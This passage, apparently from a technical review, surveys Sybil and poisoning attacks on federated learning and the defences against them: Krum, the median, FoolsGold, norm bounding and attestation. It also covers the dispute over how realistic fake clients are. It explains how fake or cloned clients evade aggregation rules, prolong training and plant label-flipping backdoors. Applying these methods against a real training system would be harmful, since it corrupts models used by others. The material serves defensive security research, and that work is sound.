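They also listed aims other than poisoning. An attacker may try to reconstruct other clients' data, find out whether that data includes a particular record, or obtain the finished model without contributing anything useful. Additional Sybils do not directly help the attacker learn about other clients' data, because every client receives the same shared model. But they give the attacker more influence over the model, which it could use to make later versions leak more.

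### Keeping training from stopping

The 2020 paper also introduced training inflation, an attack that wastes the resources of the server and the honest clients. A server can train a model for a fixed number of rounds, or it can stop when the updates become small or the error on a set of test pictures stops falling. Sybils can manipulate both the size of the updates and the test error.

Fung and colleagues demonstrated this with ten honest clients, each holding a random sample of MNIST, and five Sybils. When the Sybils poisoned the model continuously, training never met the stopping condition. A server would probably notice something was wrong, so the researchers also tried two less obvious attacks. In one, the Sybils poisoned the model for a time and then sent updates close to zero. In the other, they gradually reduced their learning rate so that training seemed to be converging slowly. In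 both, the attacker decided when training would end, and the honest clients kept using computing time and bandwidth until then. A fixed limit on the number of rounds would cap the waste but might leave the server with a model that the Sybils had kept from converging.

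## Defences that count on a majority, and the FoolsGold alternative

A server that cannot see its clients' data can still compare their updates and limit the influence of any that stand out. Most of these rules, known as robust aggregation, come from work on Byzantine faults, in which a computer may behave in any way because of a crash, a software error or an attacker. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging cannot tolerate even one faulty computer that knows what the others send. For example, if five honest clients send updates that add up to 5, a sixth can set the average to −1 by sending −11.

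### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter separately and takes the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it discards a fixed fraction of the sorted values at each end and averages the rest. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules for machines whose data all come from one source. They also showed that, for bowl-shaped loss functions, no rule can remove the attackers' influence completely. The remaining error grows in proportion to the attackers' share of the machines and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples on each machine.

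The server could instead use one client's whole update, choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but two attackers working together can defeat this rule. Suppose again that five honest updates add up to 5, and the attackers send −65 and −10. The average of all seven updates is then −10. The average always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks the attacker's update of −10.

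Blanchard and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving distant updates out of the sum. Their rule is called Krum, after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine Empire. If there are n clients and the server expects at most f attackers, it gives each update Δᵢ the score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ. The server then uses the update with the lowest score. The proof that this works requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so a server with 100 clients can tolerate up to 48 attackers.

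Krum uses only one client's update per round, whereas Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates. In the original version of Multi-Krum, the server picks these updates one at a time, and picking more of them reduces the number of attackers that the proof covers. With 100 clients, picking 30 updates reduces that number from 48 to 33. Fung and colleagues tested a simpler version, in which the server removes the f updates with the highest scores and averages the rest. They also put Multi-Krum's limit at 33% attackers.

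A model with one parameter shows how these rules respond to Sybils. Five honest clients send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, and every Sybil sends −1. The trimmed mean discards 30% of the values at each end, rounded down to a whole number of clients, and Krum uses f = 2.

| Rule | 2 Sybils | 6 Sybils | 12 Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | −0.09 | −0.41 |
| Median | 0.90 | −1 | −1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | −0.28 | −1 |
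| Krum | 1.00 | −1 | −1 |

With two Sybils, all three robust rules stay close to the honest average of 1. Krum scores each update by how far it is from its three nearest neighbours. The honest update of 1.0 has three close neighbours and scores 0.09. Each Sybil has one identical neighbour, but its other two are honest updates far away, so it scores 6.5.

Six Sybils outnumber the honest clients, and both the median and Krum return exactly the attacker's value. Krum now counts seven neighbours. A Sybil's neighbours are five copies of itself and two honest updates, so its score is still 6.5, while the best honest score has risen to 9.3 because honest clients' neighbours include Sybils. Raising f to 4, the highest value the condition allows for 11 clients, helps the attacker further, because each Sybil then needs only five neighbours, all of them copies, and its score falls to zero. The trimmed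 mean moves toward the attacker's value more gradually, and returns −1 only when there are few enough honest clients for all of them to be trimmed.

Any rule that looks only at the updates of a single round and treats all clients alike depends on an honest majority. If five clients send 1 and five send −1, the values don't show which group is honest, and a rule that follows the larger group will follow the Sybils once they outnumber the honest clients. Formal definitions of robustness therefore assume that attackers make up less than half of the clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves that a slightly changed version of Krum works with f attackers among n clients for any f below n/2, but the guarantee weakens as f approaches that limit. The error bound is proportional to the variance of the honest updates times 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With 100 clients, this factor is 6.75 for ten attackers and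 153 for 49.

These limits are useful if each attacker has to break into a separate machine, but they offer much less protection if one party can register as many clients as it likes.

### Why Krum fails earlier when clients' data differ

Sybils can defeat Krum well before they are a majority if the honest clients have different kinds of data. Blanchard and colleagues assumed that all honest updates come from the same distribution and vary little. For twelve clients, two of them attackers, their proof requires the average distance between honest updates and the true gradient to be less than about one sixth of that gradient's length. In the 2018 experiment on MNIST, each of the ten honest clients held a different digit. If, as a simplification, their updates had equal lengths and were at right angles to one another, each update's distance from their average would be three times the average's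 length, or about 18 times what the proof allows.

Krum can select a Sybil's update even when most clients are honest. Suppose there are ten honest clients and two Sybils, with f = 2, and the squared distance is 0 between the two Sybils' updates and 1 between any other pair. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours, then selects the update with the lowest score. An honest update scores 8. A Sybil's update has one neighbour at distance 0 and seven at distance 1, so it scores 7 and Krum selects it.

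Multi-Krum does little better, because it removes unusual updates and here the honest ones are unusual. With five Sybils and f = 5, honest updates still score 8 but Sybils score only 4. The server discards the five updates with the highest scores, all of them honest, so the Sybils go from a third of all clients to half of those remaining.

The median can fail when clients' data differ, even without an attacker. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give the example of clients that hold either +1 or −1 in almost equal numbers. The true average is close to zero, but the median and Krum both return +1 or −1. They also trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which each digit was rarer than the one before. When the data were divided at random, all the rules reached about 98% accuracy or more.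 When the clients' data differed, plain averaging still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had learned only the two or three most common digits.

Karimireddy and colleagues also devised an attack that needs no false data. Five of 25 clients copied the updates of one honest client, which gave that client's data too much weight. With non-IID data, accuracy was 37.3% under Krum and 64.3% under the median, but 92.7% under plain averaging. A Sybil attacker could produce a similar effect by training honestly on one set of data and registering that client six times. The server would have no grounds to reject any single update, since each would be a correct update from real data.

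They proposed a remedy called bucketing. The server divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group, and applies Krum or the median to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance between these inputs, which makes the honest ones look more alike. But one attacker can corrupt a whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs may double. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) gives the same warning and notes that such preliminary steps add computing time.

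Bucketing worked well in the original tests but not in a later comparison. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks. Under data poisoning on MNIST, Krum averaged 88.4% accuracy alone and 48.4% with bucketing. They concluded that almost no robust defence was available for non-IID data.

### The comparison with up to nine Sybils

Fung and colleagues repeated their label-flipping attack with zero to nine Sybils against Multi-Krum, the median, a trimmed mean that discarded 10% or 20% of values at each end, and their own method, FoolsGold. They set Multi-Krum's f to the exact number of Sybils, which a real server would not know.

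Multi-Krum did especially badly because it removed honest clients, whose updates varied more than the Sybils' did. The median and the trimmed mean also became inadequate as the number of Sybils grew. FoolsGold still worked against nine Sybils, both in this attack and when they planted the white-pixel backdoor.

The median failed here even though the ten honest clients outnumbered the nine Sybils. A likely reason is that only one honest client had any 1s. For a parameter that matters mainly for recognising 1s, that client might send a large positive value while the other nine honest clients send values scattered around zero. The median discards the large value as an outlier, and the Sybils' negative values then shift the median towards the lower end of the other nine honest values.

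Multi-Krum can also fail on IID data if f is too low. In Fung and colleagues' training-inflation experiment, the five Sybils could prolong training at will when the server used Multi-Krum with f = 2. The defence worked only when f was greater than the number of Sybils.

A server with its own labelled pictures might instead test each update separately and reject those that make the model worse. Fung and colleagues tried this in 2018 with 10,000 test digits and five Sybils. The test gave negative scores to 14 of the 15 clients, including nine of the ten honest ones. An update from an honest client that holds only 4s can make the model worse at the other nine digits, so this test does not separate honest clients from Sybils either.

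### How FoolsGold works

Krum is more likely to select an update that has close neighbours, whereas FoolsGold gives such an update less weight. FoolsGold relies on Sybils with a common aim sending more similar updates than honest clients, which each have their own data. The server does not need to know how many Sybils there are, and clients do not have to change how they train.

In each round, the server calculates a weight αᵢ for every client i:

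1. It adds up all the updates the client has sent so far: Hᵢ = Σₜ Δᵢ,ₜ.
2. It decides how much each parameter should count in the comparison. Parameters with large values in the model's output layer count most, because they have the greatest effect on its answers.
3. For every pair of clients, it computes the cosine similarity csᵢⱼ = (Hᵢ · Hⱼ) / (‖Hᵢ‖ ‖Hⱼ‖), using the weights from step 2.
4. It records each client's highest similarity to any other client: vᵢ = maxⱼ csᵢⱼ.
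5. If vⱼ is greater than vᵢ, it multiplies csᵢⱼ by vᵢ/vⱼ. Fung and colleagues call this step pardoning.
6. It sets αᵢ = 1 − maxⱼ csᵢⱼ, using the similarities after pardoning.
7. It divides every αᵢ by the largest one, so that at least one client has a value of 1.
8. It replaces αᵢ with κ(ln[αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ)] + 0.5), where κ is a setting that the operator chooses. This is the logit step.
9. It changes negative results to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

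The server then multiplies each client's latest update by its αᵢ and adds the results to the shared model.

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two updates. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the updates' lengths, so a Sybil cannot disguise a copied update by doubling its length.

Adding up past updates helps because Sybils with the same data still draw different random batches. Suppose each Sybil's update has a part common to all Sybils and a random part that changes every round. Over T rounds, the total length of the common part grows by a factor of T, while the random parts partly cancel, so their total length grows only by a factor of about √T. If the squared length of the random part is nine times that of the common part, two Sybils have a similarity of about 0.1 after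 one round and 0.92 after 100.

The weighting in step 2 is meant to discount differences between updates that hardly affect the model's output. For example, pixels at the edge of an MNIST picture are almost always black, so the parameters attached to them hardly influence the answer. Sybils could change those parameters to make their updates look different while pursuing the same attack. In deep networks, Fung and colleagues compared only the final layer, because it is hard to judge how much a parameter in an earlier layer contributes to a particular answer.

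The logit step turns gradual differences into nearly all-or-nothing weights. With κ = 1, the result is zero or less if

αᵢ ≤ 1/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.38

and one or more if

αᵢ ≥ e^0.5/(1 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62.

If the largest α before rescaling is close to 1, a client with a similarity above about 0.62 has no influence, one below about 0.38 has full influence, and one in between has partial influence.

### A worked example

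Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and two honest clients, H1 and H2, have a similarity of 0.1 to each other. H1 has a similarity of 0.2 to each Sybil, and H2 has a similarity of 0.1 to each Sybil.

| Client | Highest similarity (vᵢ) | After pardoning | α | α after rescaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Sybil | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| H1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
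| H2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1 |

For H1, pardoning reduces the similarity to each Sybil from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.2/0.98, or about 0.04. H1's highest similarity is now the 0.1 it shares with H2, which pardoning leaves unchanged because H2's maximum is lower. For H2, the similarity to each Sybil falls to about 0.01 and the similarity to H1 to 0.05. The Sybils do not benefit from pardoning, since no client has a higher maximum than theirs. After rescaling, the logit formula gives about −3.3 for each Sybil and 3.4 for H1, which the server sets to 0 and 1. H2's α is exactly 1, where the formula has no finite value, so the server uses 1.

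The honest clients here would have received full weight even without pardoning. Pardoning matters more for an honest client that resembles the Sybils. Without it, a client with a similarity of 0.7 to them would have an α of 0.3 and a final weight of zero. Pardoning reduces the similarity to 0.7 × 0.7/0.98 = 0.5, and the client keeps half its weight.

Adding more Sybils does not help the attacker in this example, because a client's weight depends on its closest match. A third copy would also have a similarity of about 0.98 and a weight of zero.

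Rescaling is meant to protect honest clients when there is no attack. If all clients have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, every α is 0.1, and dividing by the largest raises them all to 1. But this works only if the similarities are about equal. If one client has a highest similarity of 0.5 and the rest have 0.9 even after pardoning, rescaling gives the first client a value of 1 and the others 0.2. The others then lose their influence, though every client may be honest.

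### What the original tests found

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on four datasets: MNIST digits, photographs of ten people, network traffic, and Amazon product reviews. They used one honest client per class, which meant ten each for the digits and the photographs, 23 for the network traffic and 50 for the reviews. They left out the update history and the weighting of parameters except when testing one of these steps, so most of the results come from comparing whole updates within a single round.

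In the test with the highest proportion of attackers, 990 Sybils joined ten honest clients and tried to make the model read 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept the model's accuracy high. Majority-based rules aren't designed for attackers that make up 99% of clients, but FoolsGold can handle them because a large group of clones gives the server more chances to find a close match. In tests of every pair of true and false digits with five Sybils, the highest attack success rate was 2%.

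FoolsGold is meant for honest clients with different data, so Fung and colleagues tested what happens when the data overlap. They varied the shared proportion from 0% to 100% at five levels, separately for the honest clients and for five Sybils. At 0%, each client had examples of a single class. At 100%, each had a random sample of all classes, and only about a tenth of a Sybil's examples carried false labels. Across all 25 combinations, the attack succeeded on at most about 1% of the targeted digits or faces. Honest clients with the same mixture of data still sent somewhat different updates because they drew different random batches, while the Sybils' false labels gave their updates a common direction.

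In the 2018 tests, mixing honest and false data did not help the Sybils much either. With 20% to 80% false labels, the average success rate on MNIST never exceeded 0.3%. The attack did slightly better when clients trained on one example at a time, because the updates then varied most, and it succeeded 4.76% of the time on the Amazon reviews.

To find out which steps mattered, Fung and colleagues removed three of them, one at a time, and tested each removal on a task that should depend on the missing step.

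| Step removed | Test | Result without the step |
|---|---|---|
| History | Five Sybils on MNIST, 80% false labels, one example per update | The attack got through |
| Pardoning | Five attacks at once on network-traffic data | The attacks still failed, but the model made more errors, especially on the targeted classes |
| Logit | 990 Sybils against ten honest clients on MNIST | The Sybils poisoned the model |

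Arithmetic explains the last result. If every Sybil kept a weight of 0.02, as in the worked example before the logit step, 990 of them would have a combined weight of about 20. The ten honest clients would have a combined weight of at most 10, and only one of them would be training the model to recognise 1s.

These tests show that each step can make a difference, but not how often it does in practice. For example, Fung and colleagues chose the conditions for the history test because they make individual updates vary a lot.

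### Lone attackers and false positives

FoolsGold does worst against a single attacker, because there is no second copy of the malicious update for the server to find. If the attacker's update has a similarity of only 0.1 to any other client's, it receives full weight, as H2 does in the example.

A lone attacker can also cause an honest client to lose its influence. In one test on MNIST, a single client marked pictures with the white pixel and labelled them all as 7s. The backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised many real 7s. The honest client with the 7s had probably sent updates similar to the attacker's. Pardoning does not help if these two clients are each other's closest match, because they have the same maximum similarity and so the ratio vᵢ/vⱼ is 1. With two or more Sybils, each Sybil's closest match is usually another Sybil, so the honest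 client can be pardoned. On the network-traffic data, FoolsGold also penalised an honest client along with a lone attacker, and the model's accuracy fell.

An attacker with correctly labelled 1s might exploit this by imitating the only honest client that has them, so that a server using FoolsGold ignores both. Krum, by contrast, gives copies of an honest update too much influence.

Fung and colleagues suggested combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum to stop lone attackers. They tested this on MNIST against two attacks at once. Five Sybils sent updates computed from false data, while one other client sent an update that pointed straight from the current model to the model the attacker wanted. With f = 1, Multi-Krum had to remove only the most unusual update in each round, and FoolsGold dealt with the Sybils. Together they stopped both attacks, whereas FoolsGold alone missed the lone attacker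 and Multi-Krum alone failed against the Sybils.

Combining FoolsGold with Multi-Krum brings back a limit on the number of attackers, but only for attackers whose updates differ from one another. Multi-Krum with f = 1 also removes one update per round when nobody is attacking. If each class belongs to a single client, that update may be the only one trained on its class. Fung and colleagues found no such interference in their test.

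### Results outside the original tests

Other researchers have found FoolsGold less reliable. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged 49.9% accuracy on MNIST under data poisoning, and the attacks succeeded 47.9% of the time.

| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 89.6% | 76.7% |
| Median | 90.1% | 42.4% |
| Krum | 88.4% | 29.1% |
| Multi-Krum | 92.7% | 32.5% |
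| FoolsGold | 49.9% | 47.9% |

FoolsGold lowered the attack success rate compared with plain averaging, but it also greatly reduced accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this loss to settings that do not adapt to the data. It could arise, for example, when small differences among similar honest clients leave most of them without any influence, as in the rescaling example above.

Their tests differ from the original ones in ways that favour Krum. Half used IID data, and in the rest most clients held a mixture of digits instead of just one. The averages also include several kinds of backdoor, some of which divide the trigger pattern among the attackers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the rules would compare against simple clones when each honest client has a single class. FoolsGold did much better when attackers manipulated updates directly and the data were non-IID. With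 one gradient step per round, its average accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 45.5% for Krum and 52.3% for the median.

FoolsGold's performance also depends on the number of attackers. In MNIST tests in *XFED* (2026), it did poorly against a few malicious clients and better against more, as its design would suggest, but did worse again when their share was high. The last result is at odds with its success against 990 Sybils, although the attacks in *XFED* were not simple label flipping.

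FLTrust was the most consistent defence in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. It doesn't rely on an honest majority or on differences between honest clients. The server trains on its own small, clean dataset and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to its own. Under data poisoning on MNIST, FLTrust had an average accuracy of 94.2% and an attack success rate of 18.8%. But the operator needs trustworthy data that resemble the clients' data, and federated learning is often meant to make collecting such data unnecessary.

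### What the server has to see

FoolsGold requires the server to have access to each client's update, so it cannot be used with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates. The same is true of Krum and the median in their usual form. An operator that adopts any of these defences gives up some of the privacy that federated learning is supposed to provide.

Comparing every pair of clients also takes time. With 50 clients there are 1,225 pairs, and the calculation took less than 1.5 seconds in the 2020 tests, but a round with 5,000 phones would have about 12.5 million pairs.

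The update history helps little in systems with millions of phones, where the server usually cannot recognise a returning client. FoolsGold must then rely on a single update from each client. Hospitals that take part in every round can provide a long history, but they are also easier to identify directly.

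## How realistic are fake clients? The dispute of 2021 to 2024

Early experiments on untargeted poisoning typically used 50 to 100 clients, with the attacker controlling a fifth or more of them. A phone keyboard may have hundreds of millions of users. In 2021 researchers began to argue about whether an attacker could control a comparable share of the clients in such a system. The answer depends largely on whether the attacker has to break into real devices or can create fake ones.

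### The sceptical case

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that most research on poisoning assumed impossibly powerful attackers. Two of the four authors worked at Google, whose Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations. Papers at the time commonly assumed that an attacker controlled 25% of clients, which for Gboard would mean about 250 million phones.

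They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and gain full control of them, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or take over a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware software and keep up with frequent changes to the training code. Anyone capable of this could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might control at least 10% of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

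Shejwalkar and colleagues then tested untargeted attacks at these lower shares on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes) and Purchase (shopping records in 100 classes). The table shows the accuracy they reported in their introduction for plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% | Model poisoning by 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
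| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, although model poisoning caused a loss of nine or ten percentage points on two of the three datasets. For FEMNIST, the introduction gives a loss of two points from data poisoning and ten from model poisoning, but the results section gives about five and two. The figure of 0.01% also can't be exact for 1,000 or 5,000 clients, because it would be less than one client.

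The evidence for simple defences is stronger. In norm bounding, the server scales down any update whose length exceeds a fixed limit and then averages as usual. This kept the loss of accuracy to one point or less on all three datasets at the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss was below one point in most settings. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean did about as well but need more computation, especially Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of client updates.

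For data poisoning, the compromised clients changed the labels of all classes, in some runs to the label that a substitute model gave the lowest probability. Each had 20,000 or 50,000 false examples, while an honest client had about 20 examples on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When the researchers limited the false data to 1,000 times the honest average, the damage on these two datasets was negligible even with 1% of clients compromised. They therefore recommended capping the amount of data per client, but an attacker can get around such a cap by adding clients.

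Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a group of 50 institutions, where data poisoning had no effect even under plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning there because they thought it unlikely that anyone would break into a bank or hospital and stay undetected throughout training, or that partners bound by contract would attack each other.

All these results assume that the operator has already solved the Sybil problem. Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that a company facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it deploys federated learning. Their limits of 0.1% and 0.01% are therefore estimates of the share of real devices an attacker could take over. They do not apply to a system that lets an attacker create clients.

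### How often an attacker takes part

Shejwalkar and colleagues attributed the robustness of large systems mainly to sampling. If an attacker controls a fraction p of a large population and the server picks n clients at random, the probability that a round contains no attacker is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The table gives this probability for rounds of 50 clients, as in the FEMNIST tests, and for rounds of 300. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that a few hundred phones typically took part in each round of Google's system.

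| Attacker's share of clients | No attacker among 50 | No attacker among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| 0.1% | 95.1% | 74.1% |
| 1% | 60.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | practically 0% |

If attackers made up 0.1% of clients and each round included 50 clients, about 24 of 500 rounds would include an attacker. At 0.01%, two or three rounds would, and the model could recover in between. At 10%, nearly every round would include an attacker, with an average of five per round.

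Larger rounds include an attacker more often, but each client has less weight. On average, the attacker's share of a round is p, however many clients the server picks. Sampling therefore does little against many poisoned updates of normal size. It helps more against attacks that can ruin the model with a single enormous update, because it makes such updates rare. This agrees with the experiments, in which the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference except for model poisoning under plain averaging, where larger rounds helped the attacker.

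### Fake clients without data

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, replied that an attacker does not need to break into anyone's phone. Free emulators simulate phones that the attacker fully controls, so the attacker can ignore any security warnings.

Emulated phones have no real user data, which earlier untargeted attacks needed to construct their updates. But like every other client, they receive the current shared model w. In MPAF, the attacker chooses a bad model w′ with the same structure, for example one with random parameters, and every fake client sends

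g = λ(w′ − w)

The difference w′ − w points from the current model to the bad one, and the scaling factor λ makes the update large. Cao and Gong set λ to one million by default, though any value of at least 1 worked about as well in their tests against the trimmed mean. The attacker does not need to know how the server combines the updates.

Cao and Gong tested the attack with 1,000 genuine clients. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients reduced the model to random guessing. Under the trimmed mean, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy on Purchase by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. These are apparently percentage points, since they elsewhere call a fall from 0.85 to 0.68 an accuracy loss of 0.17. They call 100 fake clients "10%" because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but the share of all clients is 9.1%.

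The trimmed mean failed even though the server was given the number of fake clients. With 100 fake clients, the server discards the 100 highest and the 100 lowest values for each parameter. The fake values all lie at one end, so the server removes them, but it also removes 100 honest values at the other end. If the honest values follow a normal distribution, the average of the remaining 900 shifts about a fifth of a standard deviation towards the attacker's side. This small shift points towards w′ in every round, so it adds up. Sending random noise, or the reverse of the previous round's change, lowered accuracy by at most 4% in the same test, probably because the effects of different rounds partly cancelled out.

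Norm bounding did not stop the attack either. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the server shortened updates that exceeded a length limit and then applied the trimmed mean. The model's best accuracy under attack was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack. A tighter limit reduced the attacker's influence but also shortened the honest updates, which made the model worse.

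The server used every client in every round by default, but sampling as few as 1% of them made little difference. The two papers tested very different shares of attackers, so this result is consistent with the earlier ones.

Cao and Gong also objected to the sceptics' reasoning about compromised clients. They argued that security concerns the worst case, and that under plain averaging a single compromised client can badly damage a model if the server happens to pick it near the end of training. With 50 clients per round and 0.1% of all clients compromised, the final round includes an attacker about 5% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues would have missed this damage because they scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. An operator could recover the model from that round by saving earlier versions, but would need a reliable test to identify it.

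Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, made fake clients harder to filter out. At the start, their attacker randomly chooses whether to push each parameter up or down, and keeps that choice throughout training. The attacker then compares successive versions of the shared model to see whether the parameters move in the chosen directions more often than chance would explain. If not, a defence is probably removing the fake updates, so the attacker makes them smaller.

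The experiments included 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones, and the server sampled 10% of all clients per round. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, the attack raised the error rate by 15.84 to 90.67 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model performed close to random guessing or worse. FLTrust, which relies on the server's own clean data, was among the defences that failed.

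### Where fake clients can join, and what they cost

Mozaffari and colleagues argued that the two sides were describing different systems. Apps such as Gboard and Siri have protections against Sybils, so an attacker would have to compromise real devices. Fake clients are more plausible in apps built on less secure third-party software, or in a model trained on data from the users of a social network with many fake accounts. They placed networks of traffic cameras and Wi-Fi routers between these cases. An attacker there might take over a few working devices and add many fake ones.

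They designed a hybrid attack for such networks. The attacker copies the data from a few compromised clients and trains an image generator on it. The fake clients then train on the generated images, which helps the attacker construct harmful updates that resemble honest ones.

Their prices assume that renting a hijacked device costs $1 and that only 1% of such devices run the app under attack. The attacker therefore has to rent 100 devices to find one with real data, so a compromised client costs $100 and a fake one $1. In the hybrid attack, the other 99 devices can serve as fake clients.

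The next table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 10% of all clients were malicious. There were 1,000 genuine clients before the attack, and the server sampled 25 clients per round.

| Malicious clients | Price | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 |
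| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 |

One compromised client made a large difference, especially against Multi-Krum, which had excluded most of the fake clients without data. With five compromised clients, the hybrid attack did almost as much damage as 100 compromised clients at a twentieth of the price. Just copying the stolen pictures to all the fake clients worked much less well, and with five compromised clients, accuracy under Multi-Krum fell by only 6.5 points.

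The damage varied greatly between datasets. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points when 10% of clients were fake, and by 9.9 points when 30% were.

The price also depends on the size of the system. For 10% of the clients in an app with a billion real users to be fake, an attacker would need about 111 million fake clients. At $1 each, they would cost $111 million, even if the operator let them all in. For an app with 1,000 real users, the same share would cost about $111. New and small applications are therefore much more exposed to untargeted attacks by fake clients than the large keyboard apps that dominate the discussion.

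### Later tests under realistic conditions

Researchers still disagree about what counts as realistic. In *BadSampler*, Liu, Wang and Yuan (2024) presented an untargeted attack designed for practical conditions. Malicious clients keep their correct labels but train mainly on the examples that are hardest for the model. The paper assumed that up to 10% of clients could be compromised, 100 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered practical.

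*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 attacks with 1% to 10% malicious clients. In each round, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random and used plain averaging to combine their updates. The clients differed in their data, computing speed and network connections, and attackers could not enlarge their updates or see those of honest clients. Many attacks that had looked strong in idealised tests became unstable, worked only on some datasets, or visibly damaged the model's ordinary performance.

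Part of the reason is that earlier tests often guaranteed the attacker a fixed number of places in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of getting at least four of the ten places. Someone who can create clients freely might reach that number, but Chen and colleagues considered only compromised clients.

Their work is less reassuring for operators than for sceptics. Of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed, 11 offered no defence against poisoning, not even Krum. An operator who relies on such a platform's default settings has to keep fake clients out by other means.

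### What this means for label flipping

Shejwalkar and colleagues, Cao and Gong, and Mozaffari and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which aim to lower a model's overall accuracy. To do that, an attacker has to outweigh honest clients on most of what the model learns, while label flipping only requires outweighing them on one class. A share of fake clients that is harmless in an untargeted attack may therefore be enough for label flipping to succeed.

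Suppose that 50 of 100,000 honest clients hold examples of a rare class, and an attacker adds 100 Sybils with the same kind of examples under a false label. The Sybils make up 0.1% of all clients, within the limit that the sceptics considered practical. If the server samples 50 clients per round, at least one honest client with the rare class takes part in about 2.5% of rounds, and at least one Sybil in about 4.9%. Both groups take part in fewer rounds because of sampling, but the Sybils still outnumber the honest clients with the rare class two to one on average. Norm bounding would probably help little, since false labels can produce updates of ordinary length.

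The same 100 Sybils would have almost no effect on a common class. If that class made up a tenth of every honest client's data and all of the Sybils' data, only about 1% of its labels would be false.

This example extends the arithmetic of the 2018 experiment to a larger system, and deep networks may behave differently. But the sceptics made a similar distinction. In an appendix, Shejwalkar and colleagues noted that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences but does not lower overall accuracy even in an unprotected system. Cao and Gong suggested that an attacker could turn MPAF into a targeted attack by choosing a backdoored model as w′, but left this to future work.

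### Device attestation

Large operators mainly defend against emulated phones with remote attestation, in which a device proves to a server that it is genuine and runs the expected software. Bonawitz and colleagues wanted phones to take part anonymously, so Google's system could not check users' identities and instead used Android's attestation service to admit only genuine devices and apps. This should exclude most emulators, and it gives some protection against phones an attacker has modified.

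Other developers can use similar services. *Project Florida* (2023) describes a platform that requires an attestation certificate before a device can join, and supports certificates from Google and Huawei. In *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025), Zhang, Jin and colleagues proposed checking the training as well. In their system, a protected part of the device's processor records how the training program runs and sends the server a signed report. In tests on small internet-connected devices, the system needed little extra time or memory.

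Attestation shows that a phone is real, but not that its owner has only one. Bonawitz and colleagues said they had not addressed "content farms", whose operators could steer a model with many unmodified phones. Such an operator could poison a keyboard model just by typing the wrong words. At $25 per phone, 112 real phones would cost $2,800, which is still affordable, though 25 times the price of the fake clients in Mozaffari and colleagues' example.

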